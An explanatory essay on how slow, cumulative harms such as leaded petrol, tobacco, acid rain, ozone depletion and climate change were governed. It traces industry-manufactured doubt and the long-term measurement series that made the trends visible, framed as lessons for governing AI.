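# Lessons for AI from governing slow, cumulative harms such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and tobacco

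## What makes a slow, cumulative harm hard to govern

A slow, cumulative harm is damage that grows over years or decades as something builds up, such as lead in soil and blood, acid in lakes or carbon dioxide in the air. It spreads over many people, and governments seldom have to act on any particular day. Six such harms have a record long enough to study: leaded petrol, tobacco, acid rain, the depletion of the ozone layer, antibiotic resistance (bacteria evolving until the drugs no longer kill them) and climate change. Scientists warned about all six well before governments did much, in some cases half a century before.

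People who work on AI have recently started reading this history. Some researchers expect the harms of advanced AI to accumulate similarly over years, with no single moment that compels anyone to act. If they are right, the six older cases are the closest thing to a test of the laws, treaties and lawsuits that people now propose for AI.

### Creeping crises

Scholars of crisis management long concentrated on sudden emergencies. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) gave a working definition of a slower kind, the creeping crisis, as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Under their definition, precursor events foreshadow the threat, politicians and the public give it varying amounts of attention, and the authorities deal with it only partly or insufficiently.

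They place the idea in 't Hart and Boin's earlier grid, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and how quickly they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning crisis | Long-shadow crisis |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic crisis | Slow-burning, or creeping, crisis |

A creeping crisis has no clear start or finish, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, the textbook fast-burning case. Boin and colleagues list antibiotic resistance and climate change as examples of creeping crises. Years of overprescription show up as a superbug in a hospital, and a warming climate shows up as a forest fire in Sweden. Officials can then treat the outbreak or the fire as the whole problem. Once they contain it, attention drops, while the underlying trend continues.

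In a creeping crisis, the threat and the attention people pay to it don't necessarily rise and fall together. This also distinguishes a creeping crisis from what policy scholars call a "wicked problem", one that resists every solution. Research on wicked problems assumes that people at least agree the problem exists, as Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021) point out in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, but in a creeping crisis they often don't.

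A slow harm is also hard to govern because it is unclear whose job it is. Modern governments have risk managers, who handle defined threats with roughly known odds, and crisis managers, who handle emergencies. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, argue that a slow threat fits neither role because it is too vague for risk managers to calculate and not urgent enough for crisis managers. Politicians also have a reason to avoid taking responsibility for a long-running problem, since doing so invites the question of why nobody dealt with it earlier.

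Earlier action is not always better. Boin and colleagues concede that many problems solve themselves, and that a government that imposes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain may quickly lose the public's trust.

### Stocks and flows

The physical side of the difficulty is a matter of arithmetic. A flow is the amount that arrives each year, and a stock is the total in place. One line connects them:

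S(t+1) = (1 − d) S(t) + E

S(t) is the stock in year t, E is the amount emitters add that year, and d is the share of the stock that decays or drains away each year. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) uses the same equation with different letters. If d is 0, the stock is the sum of everything anyone has emitted, and if d is 1, it is only this year's emissions. Airborne particles behave much like a flow, but carbon dioxide and the chemicals that destroy ozone persist, so their harm depends on the stock.

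Suppose d is 1% a year and emitters add one unit every year, starting from a stock of zero. The stock is about 9.6 units after ten years, 50 after 69 years and 63 after a century. It levels off at E/d, which here is 100 units, because the 1% lost each year then equals the one unit added. The half-life is 69 years, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is about one half. The stock therefore takes 69 years to get halfway to its limit, and would take another 69 to halve if emissions stopped. If every emitter stops at the end of the first century, about 23 of the 63 units are still there a hundred years later.

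Intuition is especially misleading about partial cuts. In year 50 of this example, the stock is 39.5 units and about 0.4 units decay each year. If emissions then halve to 0.5 units a year, they still exceed decay, so the stock keeps rising slowly towards a new ceiling of 50 units. A government could make the largest cut in history and still see the damage worsen for decades.

Real forecasts have had this shape. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone would be lost if the world kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) at the 1977 rate. According to an article in the Cato Institute's archive, the estimate was that the ozone layer would eventually lose 16.5%, give or take 11.5 points, with half of that loss coming within 35 years. This corresponds to a d of about 2% in the simple formula. Even with constant emissions,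 ozone loss would have worsened for decades before levelling off, and CFC releases were then growing by 7% a year.

A single decay rate oversimplifies how carbon dioxide behaves, because some of it leaves the air quickly and some stays for thousands of years. Newell and Pizer allow for the quick part by counting only 64% of each year's carbon emissions. On that basis, the excess carbon in the atmosphere in 1998 was about 34 times the amount added that year. Stopping all emissions worldwide for a year would therefore have made the excess about 3% smaller, a change no electorate would notice.

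Even highly educated people can misunderstand how a harm accumulates. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description of how carbon dioxide accumulates, then asked them to sketch the emissions path that would stabilise its concentration. The task needs no calculus, only the recognition that emissions must fall until they equal what oceans and plants remove. At the time, emissions were about double that amount. Of the 212 participants, 84% drew something that broke the rules of accumulation. Most thought the concentration could hold steady while more carbon dioxide entered the atmosphere than left it.

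The mistake matters for policy because it makes "wait and see" look prudent. Waiting is reasonable when a problem stops soon after its cause is removed, as a kettle stops boiling once it is off the heat. But when the half-life is 69 years, by the time there is proof of serious harm, the next two generations will have to live with it. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this misunderstanding may explain weak public support for emission cuts better than impatience or scientific uncertainty does. That is a conjecture, since a sketching test cannot show why people vote as they do, and there are other explanations unrelated to arithmetic.

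### Four obstacles to early action

Even when a substance does not linger, the harm it causes can be hard to govern because disease may take decades to appear. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies, reports that the gap between first exposure and visible effect was so long for asbestos and CFCs that decades of injury were already unavoidable by the time anyone could have stopped the exposure. Officials also have little incentive to act early, since they bear the burden immediately, while the people who benefit later will credit someone else or, more probably, no one. Discounting in economic appraisals further weakens the case for acting early, because it reduces a future cost by a set percentage for every year until it falls due.

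Slow harms are also hard to govern because controls on them usually concentrate costs on a few producers and spread benefits over everyone. For example, a rule might cost five companies a total of $1 billion a year and save 100 million people $20 each, for a net gain of $1 billion. Each company would have $200 million a year at stake and would hire lawyers, lobbyists and scientists to protect it, while hardly anyone would study the rule to save $20. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a one-page teaching grid, labels the combination of concentrated costs and dispersed benefits "entrepreneurial politics". Such a policy tends to need an entrepreneur, an official or campaigner willing to organise people who have too little at stake to organise themselves.

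The public shares responsibility for slow harms, because people like cheap antibiotics and like driving. Boin and colleagues observe that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it, because so many people depend on the conditions that produce it. The more a harmful product is part of ordinary life, the less the conflict over governing it resembles one between a few firms and everyone else.

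Free riding is the same problem between countries. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut a tonne of pollution for $50, and each tonne cut spares every country $20 of damage, or $200 across all ten. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and gains $200, a net gain of $150. A country that cuts alone pays $50 and gains only $20. If the other nine cut, a country that sits out gains $180, which is more than the $150 it would net by joining them. Each government therefore does better by leaving the cuts to the others, even though all of them can see that the joint deal is good.

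The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, required only industrialised countries to cut emissions, to an average of 4% below 1990 levels according to Newell and Pizer. They calculated that this would reduce the carbon added worldwide each year by about 5.5% from what they otherwise expected, because the countries without limits would soon produce about half of all emissions. Those countries could reasonably argue that rich countries had emitted most of the carbon already in the atmosphere. With a cumulative pollutant, who should cut depends on whether you count current emissions or past ones, which makes free riding much easier to justify.

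Finally, slow harms lack a focusing event. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) assessed the COVID-19 pandemic against it in *During Disaster*. Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, to do harm or reveal possible harm in a definable place or community, and to become known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill met this definition, and it broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Lead accumulating in children's blood meets almost none of these criteria. People notice slow problems through indicators instead, which are statistics that somebody has to collect, publish and persuade others to read.

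Slow harms lack the sudden shock that seems to attract attention, at least in the United States and for infectious disease. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of human cases in several disease outbreaks with mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. Apart from COVID-19, only SARS, which flared up and subsided within months in 2003, had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both. Avian influenza lasted for years without having that effect.

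But attention does not guarantee a remedy. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters change no policy at all, and that school shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the agenda but lead to little legislation. Avian influenza did lead American policymakers to revisit their emergency organisation and the liability rules for vaccines. A slow-moving indicator like this can therefore bring about modest reform, even though a sudden shock sometimes brings about none.

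### Six cases and their delays

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection covers ozone depletion, sulphur pollution and antibiotics in animal feed. Its second volume, from 2013, adds lead in petrol, environmental tobacco smoke and climate change. The delays between a clear warning and the first strong control vary widely across these cases.

- Ozone depletion: two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone, and the Montreal Protocol set binding international limits in 1987, 13 years later.
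- Acid rain: in 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén blamed sulphur from other countries' chimneys for acid rain over Scandinavia, and a protocol of 1985 committed its members to cut sulphur, 18 years later.
- Tobacco: large studies in Britain and the United States tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and Britain took cigarette advertising off television in 1965, but a world tobacco treaty came into force only in 2005.
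- Leaded petrol: American public-health scientists raised the alarm in 1922, before the fuel went on sale, and the US government issued its first rules to phase the lead down in 1973, 51 years later.
- Antibiotic resistance: Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria; Sweden stopped farmers using antibiotics to fatten animals in 1986, and no treaty yet limits their use worldwide.
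- Climate change: scientific advisers warned the US president about carbon dioxide in 1965, and 61 years and several treaties later no agreement has brought about a sustained fall in world emissions.

These dates involve judgement. The climate delay is far longer if counted from Svante Arrhenius's 1896 calculation, and the ozone delay is shorter if counted only to the 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans. The sample is also biased, because all six warnings turned out to be right. Scares that came to nothing leave no comparable literature, so the list cannot show how often early warnings are right.

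The four obstacles are far from deciding the outcome on their own. Leaded petrol did much of its harm in the country that burned it, so any government could have acted alone and kept most of the benefit. The United States still took half a century to act. Ozone depletion required many countries to act together against a harm that was mostly in the future, and they did so in 13 years.

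## 1921 to 1990s: early warnings and organised doubt

The United States lost half a century over leaded petrol, much of it to an argument about proof. The producers won that argument in 1925 with a simple rule about who had to prove what. Thirty years later, the cigarette companies turned the same argument into a permanent operation with its own budget, scientists and publicists. This is usually called manufactured doubt, an organised effort by an interested party to make settled or strengthening evidence look unsettled.

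### Leaded petrol and Kehoe's rule

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a highly poisonous liquid, stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that in December 1922 the US Surgeon General asked DuPont, which was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered its effect on public health. Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who had led the discovery, answered that nobody had any experimental data, but that the average street would probably hold too little lead to detect.

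General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes, since few people would have believed a study by the company itself. In September 1923 the company asked the bureau not to give the press progress reports, and in June 1924 the bureau agreed to let the company comment on manuscripts. That August the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked the bureau to add the word "approval" to the terms. The bureau agreed, which gave Ethyl a veto over government research into its own product.

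In late October 1924, five of the 49 people working in one unit of a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 more suffered palsies, tremors or hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary finding that the public was in no danger. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths across three plants and more than 300 men driven psychotic.

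The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognised the danger. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised Ethyl, promised instead that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol immediately if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. But he argued that nobody should throw away so useful a product on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later named this position the Kehoe rule, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998).

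The problem with this position, which sounds like ordinary respect for evidence, is that sales continue during the investigation. The company was right to sell the product if it turns out to be harmless, but otherwise the public suffers the damage until somebody proves it. Proof comes late for a poison that builds up, and later still if the company is also doing the research.

The conference asked for an independent inquiry, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee. It compared 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. The drivers who used leaded petrol had done so for two years. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that states regulated the fuel properly. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further study. The Public Health Service left the follow-up to the industry, and Kehoe, who ran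 it, found no hazard. According to Needleman, industry provided virtually all the money for lead research for the next fifty years, and most of it went to Kehoe.

Kehoe's central claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in workers who never handled the additive, but they worked in the same plant as the men who did. When critics pointed this out, he went to a village in Mexico and found lead there too, in people who ate from crockery that contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, working in an exceptionally clean laboratory, estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural level of lead. By the early 1970s the United States was adding over 270,000 tons of lead a year to its petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reversed Kehoe's rule in 1972, when it proposed lead limits on the grounds that the law did not require irrefutable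 evidence of harm, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

### The smoking studies of 1950

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports a case-control study of why, which compared the pasts of people who had the disease with those of similar people who didn't. Between April 1948 and October 1949, four interviewers questioned patients in 20 London hospitals. Each of 709 lung-cancer patients was matched with a patient without cancer at the same hospital, of the same sex and five-year age group. To check people's memories, the interviewers questioned 50 of the comparison patients again at least six months later, and the two sets of answers agreed well enough to show general trends.

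| Men in the study | Lung cancer | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Had smoked | 647 | 622 |
| Had never smoked regularly | 2 | 27 |
| Smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day | 168 | 84 |

Nearly all the men had smoked, which made the link easy to miss, but non-smokers were much rarer among the cancer patients. Those patients included 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers, or about 324 to 1. Among the other men, the ratio was 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. The first ratio is about 14 times the second, which for a rare disease means that smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to develop it.

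Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar study in the United States a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of their 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 14.6% of other hospital patients, and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1%. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) puts the increase in risk in this study at nearly sevenfold, though the percentages for non-smokers imply about thirteenfold. A badly chosen comparison group could not explain an increase of either size.

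Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember, so the British team enrolled 40,701 doctors, recorded how much they smoked and then tracked deaths among them. Over the next four and a half years, the yearly death rate from lung cancer among the men was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Faulty memory could not explain these differences, because the doctors had reported their smoking before they fell ill.

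### Doubt as a product

Experiments on mice alarmed the cigarette companies most. Wynder and Graham had produced cancers by painting tobacco tar on the animals' skin, and Graham told TIME, in *Beyond Any Doubt*, that the link between tobacco and cancer was proved. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the leading American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and they soon hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

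The PR firm's staff had little faith in advertising because they thought the public would dismiss it as self-interested. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, reports that they also rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. They proposed taking control of the science, and began looking for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and disease.

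The result was the Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers, a full-page notice that ran in 448 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The text, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, opens with the mouse experiments and devotes a couple of sentences to the evidence from human patients, suggesting that the statistics might equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. The signatories called public health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised a Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". Although their advisers had warned against blanket assurances, they also declared that their products were not injurious.

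Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, took the job. In 1960 he testified that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. His deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, so the technique may be older than the cigarette campaign.

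Company scientists were less doubtful. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. The public learned of his review decades later, when lawsuits opened the company's files. A group that Surgeon General Leroy Burney set up in 1956 reviewed 18 studies and confirmed that smoking caused lung cancer, according to the ABA Journal's *Surgeon General links smoking and lung cancer*. His successor, Luther Terry, let the tobacco industry veto candidates for a ten-man committee so that nobody could call it biased. On 11 January 1964 the committee published a 387-page report concluding that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men.

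The campaign was still going in 1969, when an executive at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product". The executive described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as a way to establish a controversy. This strategy could work without convincing anyone that cigarettes were safe, as long as people believed the experts were still arguing.

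Put together, the lead and tobacco campaigns yield a method with five steps.

1. Fund research next to the question. Work on the general biology of cancer produces respectable papers and grateful scientists, and cannot convict cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of scientists whom the tobacco committee's successor had funded, one in six thought their research had anything to do with smoking and health.
2. Demand certainty. No study rules out every other explanation, so a company that will accept only proof can always find something missing, a complaint now heard in the dispute over evidence about AI. A lead-industry editorial of 1975, which Nriagu quotes, admitted ignorance of effects too small to measure and called this a reason for more research but not for strict limits.
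3. Amplify dissenters. They need not be dishonest or even paid. If reporters quote one scientist from each side, a lopsided field looks evenly split.
4. Attack individuals. After his 1965 paper, Patterson recalled, men from Ethyl tried to buy him with research money. He lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired.
5. Promise more study. The promise sounds responsible and has no end date. In 1972 a Philip Morris vice-president was still saying "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it", which is Kehoe's rule almost word for word.

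The campaigns were less uniform than the usual word for them, "playbook", suggests. Few used all five tactics, and the most famous one began by ruling out personal attacks.

### Acid rain, ozone and climate

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known account of how the method spread. It follows a few physicists who became prominent in Cold War science and then took part in a series of environmental disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped R. J. Reynolds give away $45 million for medical research from 1979. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which first defended President Reagan's missile shield and later disputed the science of global warming. Fred Singer stressed uncertainty and cost while on a White House panel on acid rain, and later disputed the evidence on ozone,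 second-hand smoke and climate.

The ozone campaign was rougher than anything Hill & Knowlton had planned. Full-page newspaper advertisements disputed the findings of Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974, and a trade magazine suggested that the two were Soviet agents. Companies also worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for ozone research likely to find fault with CFCs, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

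On climate, the main organisation was the Global Climate Coalition, which American manufacturers, oil and coal companies, carmakers and electricity firms set up in 1989. In 1996 it accused Benjamin Santer of improperly altering a chapter that found a human influence on the climate. Santer was a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, and had revised the chapter in response to reviewers, as the panel's procedure required. The coalition's technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, and that the sceptics' theories offered no convincing argument against it. The coalition's managers cut the passage about the sceptics. Scientists at Exxon, a coalition member, had been projecting the warming since the late 1970s.

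### How much difference doubt made

Not every early sceptic was bought by the lead industry. Even Rosner and Markowitz, who are critics of it, accept that the evidence in 1925 was ambiguous. Doctors could not then explain why lead made one man ill but apparently not another, and most of the public-health experts at the conference thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof.

The smoking studies also met plenty of resistance that the tobacco industry hadn't paid for. Doll and Hill first suspected road tar and exhaust fumes. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over an earlier, smaller study because its editors didn't know the design, and most doctors smoked. Thun writes that people took the 1950 results as provocative rather than conclusive. Berridge writes in *Medicine and the Public* that statistical evidence of this kind had carried little weight in Britain in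 the 1940s because few saw it as a legitimate way to explain a disease. Scepticism was normal in 1950, but by 1964 a sceptic had to explain away the studies of doctors and mice and several government reviews, and the charge of manufactured doubt is strong for that later period.

Motives are harder to establish. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol, while secretly working as a paid consultant to Ethyl. He also seems to have been sincere. In private he accepted that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that progress could not survive restrictions on that basis. Howard (2011), reviewing *The Polluters*, a history of the chemical industry, similarly notes that many scientists and engineers meant well and thought they knew best how to manage pollution.

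Oreskes and Conway do not claim that money explains everything either. The physicists they describe feared that environmental rules would lead to socialism, and would probably have opposed them without being paid. Some of their portraits are disputed. William Nierenberg, another founder of the Marshall Institute, chaired the committee that wrote a 1983 Academy report on carbon dioxide. They say the report played down the danger for political reasons. His son Nicolas and two co-authors argued from archival records in 2010 that it reflected what the committee's scientists thought at the time.

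The ozone case suggests that doubt does not always decide the outcome. The attacks came early and were vicious, yet the United States banned most CFC spray cans within four years of the first warning. Andersen and colleagues judge that the sceptics were relatively ineffective because trusted scientists turned complicated findings into reports that officials and companies could use. Their own work on the ozone treaty may incline them to this view, and refrigeration firms kept denying the science until 1988. Industry money also helped. A panel of 19 chemical companies funded at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories, and some of that research supported the case against the companies' own product.

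The clearest measurement of doubt succeeding covers one document, the EPA's assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke. When the EPA began work on it, Philip Morris adopted a strategy it called "sand in the gears", with help from a congressman. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that the strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The delay led to more illness, but it was much shorter than the decades people usually blame on such campaigns.

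The effect on public opinion is less clear. American cigarette consumption peaked at 4,345 per person in 1963, the year before Terry's report, according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. In Gallup polls, 44% of Americans believed smoking caused cancer in 1958, and 78% did by 1968. So the industry could not stop people from learning, though it may well have slowed them, and nicotine would have kept many smoking whatever they believed. An experiment that the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues published in 2017 provides better evidence. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a petition that denied the consensus lowered it by about 9. People who saw both ended up roughly where they started. The study measured beliefs straight afterwards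 and did not measure any effect on votes.

In climate policy, the effect of organised doubt is hard to separate from the effects of cost and ideology. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science. The Global Climate Coalition had lobbied on cost and fairness as well as on uncertainty, so it is unclear from the vote which argument mattered. In 2001, after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, State Department briefing notes for a meeting with the coalition thanked it for its part in the decision. The thanks may have been flattery, but they are about the most direct evidence available that the coalition influenced policy.

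## 1957 to 1988: long measurement series that made slow trends visible

Kehoe's rule left the public to prove that a product was doing harm. Proving a slow trend requires repeating the same measurement in the same way for years. Five sets of measurements provided much of this evidence for carbon dioxide, acid rain, ozone and lead. Most began as ordinary research, before anyone was arguing about the results.

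| Measurements | What scientists measured | Start | A decision they fed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauna Loa, Hawaii | Carbon dioxide in air | 1958 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 34 |
| Hubbard Brook, New Hampshire | Chemistry of rain and streams | 1963 | US Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | 27 |
| Halley Bay, Antarctica | Ozone overhead | 1957 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 30 |
| Clair Patterson's samples | Lead in seawater, ice and bone | Early 1960s | First US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | About 10 |
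| NHANES II, a US health survey | Lead in blood | 1976 | Tighter US limits, 1982 and 1985 | 6 |

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. The US Weather Bureau initially funded the work, according to *Carbon Monitoring* (2007), a fact sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The money came through the International Geophysical Year, a joint effort by 67 countries to measure the physical Earth.

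Keeling's instrument shone infrared light through a stream of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, so less light reached the far end when the air contained more of the gas. Such instruments drift, so he kept checking his against tanks of air with known carbon dioxide concentrations. The observatory still does this, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa* describes 15 minutes of calibration on each side of every hourly sample.

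The first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm). Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon in summer and release it in winter, so the level at Mauna Loa swings by about 6 ppm within a year. In the early 1960s the underlying rise was less than 1 ppm a year. Anyone who measured once in May and again in October of the following year would have concluded that carbon dioxide was falling. Keeling could compare each May with the previous May. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) quotes his son Ralph, who took over the programme in 2005, arguing that continuous records from Mauna Loa and the South Pole gave convincing evidence of a rise within a few years. He wrote that it would have taken decades with measurements as rare as those of Atlantic currents.

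The rise in carbon dioxide has since sped up. Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026) reproduces NOAA figures that put average growth at about 1.6 ppm a year in the 1980s and 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025. Keeling couldn't measure the baseline himself, but air bubbles in ancient ice show that carbon dioxide held steady at 270 to 280 ppm from the end of the last ice age until about 1850.

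### Rain at Hubbard Brook

In 1963 the ecologist Gene Likens and his colleagues started collecting rain and stream water every week in a New Hampshire forest to learn how forests gain and lose nutrients. Each valley there sits on nearly watertight rock, so almost everything that arrives in the rain and is not stored leaves by one stream. The researchers could therefore measure both what entered a valley and what left it.

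They found that the rain was acidic, with an average pH of about 4.1 in the early years. Carbon dioxide in clean air lowers the pH of rain only to about 5.6. Each whole step down the pH scale is a tenfold increase in acidity, so this rain was about 30 times as acidic as rain in clean air. The Cary Institute's *The Hubbard Brook Watershed Ecosystem Record* credits the measurements with the discovery of acid rain in North America.

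The series was even more useful in the argument about remedies. American sulphur emissions had been falling since the early 1970s, and sulphate in the rain at Hubbard Brook had fallen with them. This was evidence against the electricity companies' claim that atmospheric chemistry was so complicated that cutting emissions might not reduce acid rain by much. It mattered a good deal in the debate before Congress passed the 1990 amendments.

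*Air pollution success stories in the United States* (Sullivan, Driscoll and colleagues, 2018) reports that the acidity of the rain has dropped by more than 60 microequivalents per litre since the 1960s. Rain at pH 4.1 contains about 80, so most of the acid has gone. But decades of acid rain washed calcium out of the soil, and this may take many decades or longer to return. Soil calcium is a stock that recovers slowly even after the flow of acid falls, so a researcher who had measured only the rain would have concluded that the problem was nearly over.

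### Ozone over Halley Bay

British scientists began regular ozone measurements at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, for the same Geophysical Year as Keeling's. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs strongly. When there is less ozone overhead, more of that wavelength gets through. The results are in Dobson units, and 100 units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.

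In the early 1980s Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey was working through a backlog of these readings. Newspapers were running many stories about spray cans and the ozone layer, and he hoped to reassure visitors to an open day by showing that recent values matched those from 20 years earlier, but the recent values were lower. In May 1985 Shanklin, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner reported in *Nature* that October ozone over the station had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984.

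An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been passing over Antarctica since late 1978. NASA's software flagged any ozone reading under 180 units as a probable error but kept it, contrary to a popular story that it threw the low readings away. By 1984 NASA's scientists had noticed a growing number of flags over Antarctica, but when they checked against the ground station at the South Pole, it was wrongly reporting a normal 300 units. The NASA team was still sorting this out when the British paper appeared. In 1986 the team published maps showing that the loss covered the whole continent.

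The filter was sensible, since most anomalous readings are errors, but it was based on what scientists expected ozone to do. Farman's group had 27 years of readings from one place and a second instrument to check the first, which made it easier to believe a measurement that no theory had predicted.

The discovery also changed how people talked about ozone depletion, which they had thought of as a gradual thinning and now called a hole. Publication turned a slow trend into something close to a focusing event, two years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

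### Lead in ice and in blood

In the 1950s, Patterson calculated the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. His early results made no sense until he realised that lead from the air, the glassware and his own clothes was contaminating the samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, then used the same methods to measure lead in seawater. Surface water held more lead than deep water, which suggested that the lead had arrived recently and from above.

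Patterson and two colleagues cut blocks from Greenland snow layers of known age. In 1969 they reported that lead in the snow had risen from less than 0.001 micrograms per kilogram in 800 BC to more than 0.2 in 1965, at least a 200-fold increase. It rose fastest after 1940, as traffic grew. The ice provided a baseline from before the pollution, which Kehoe's tests on people had lacked.

Lead contamination in laboratories continued to mislead others for years. In 1980 Patterson and Dorothy Settle reported that canned tuna contained about 10,000 times the natural level of lead. Nobody had noticed, because the laboratories testing fresh tuna were contaminating their samples with lead.

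A government health survey measured, almost by accident, how lead from petrol was affecting living Americans. The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES II, sent mobile clinics to 64 places between 1976 and 1980 and tested the blood of nearly 10,000 people for lead. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, a drop of 37%. Over the same four years, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by about half.

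The survey was not designed to measure a trend. Its clinics visited different towns in different years, so the fall might only have reflected the order of the visits. Annest's team adjusted for region, season, income, age, race and how urban each place was, and the fall remained. The lead industry disputed the analysis, but an outside panel of statisticians reviewed it and accepted that petrol was an important cause. Petrol's exact share is harder to determine, because food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans during these years.

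The survey mattered because its early results were available in 1982, when the EPA was considering looser limits on lead in petrol. The agency tightened the limits instead. Sullivan and colleagues put the eventual fall in airborne lead at more than 95%.

### What made them useful

Each of these series can be summarized as a number that a politician can repeat. Keeling's curve needs no explanation beyond the fact that it goes up. Hubbard Brook produced data on dozens of chemicals, but only the data on acidity and sulphate reached Congress.

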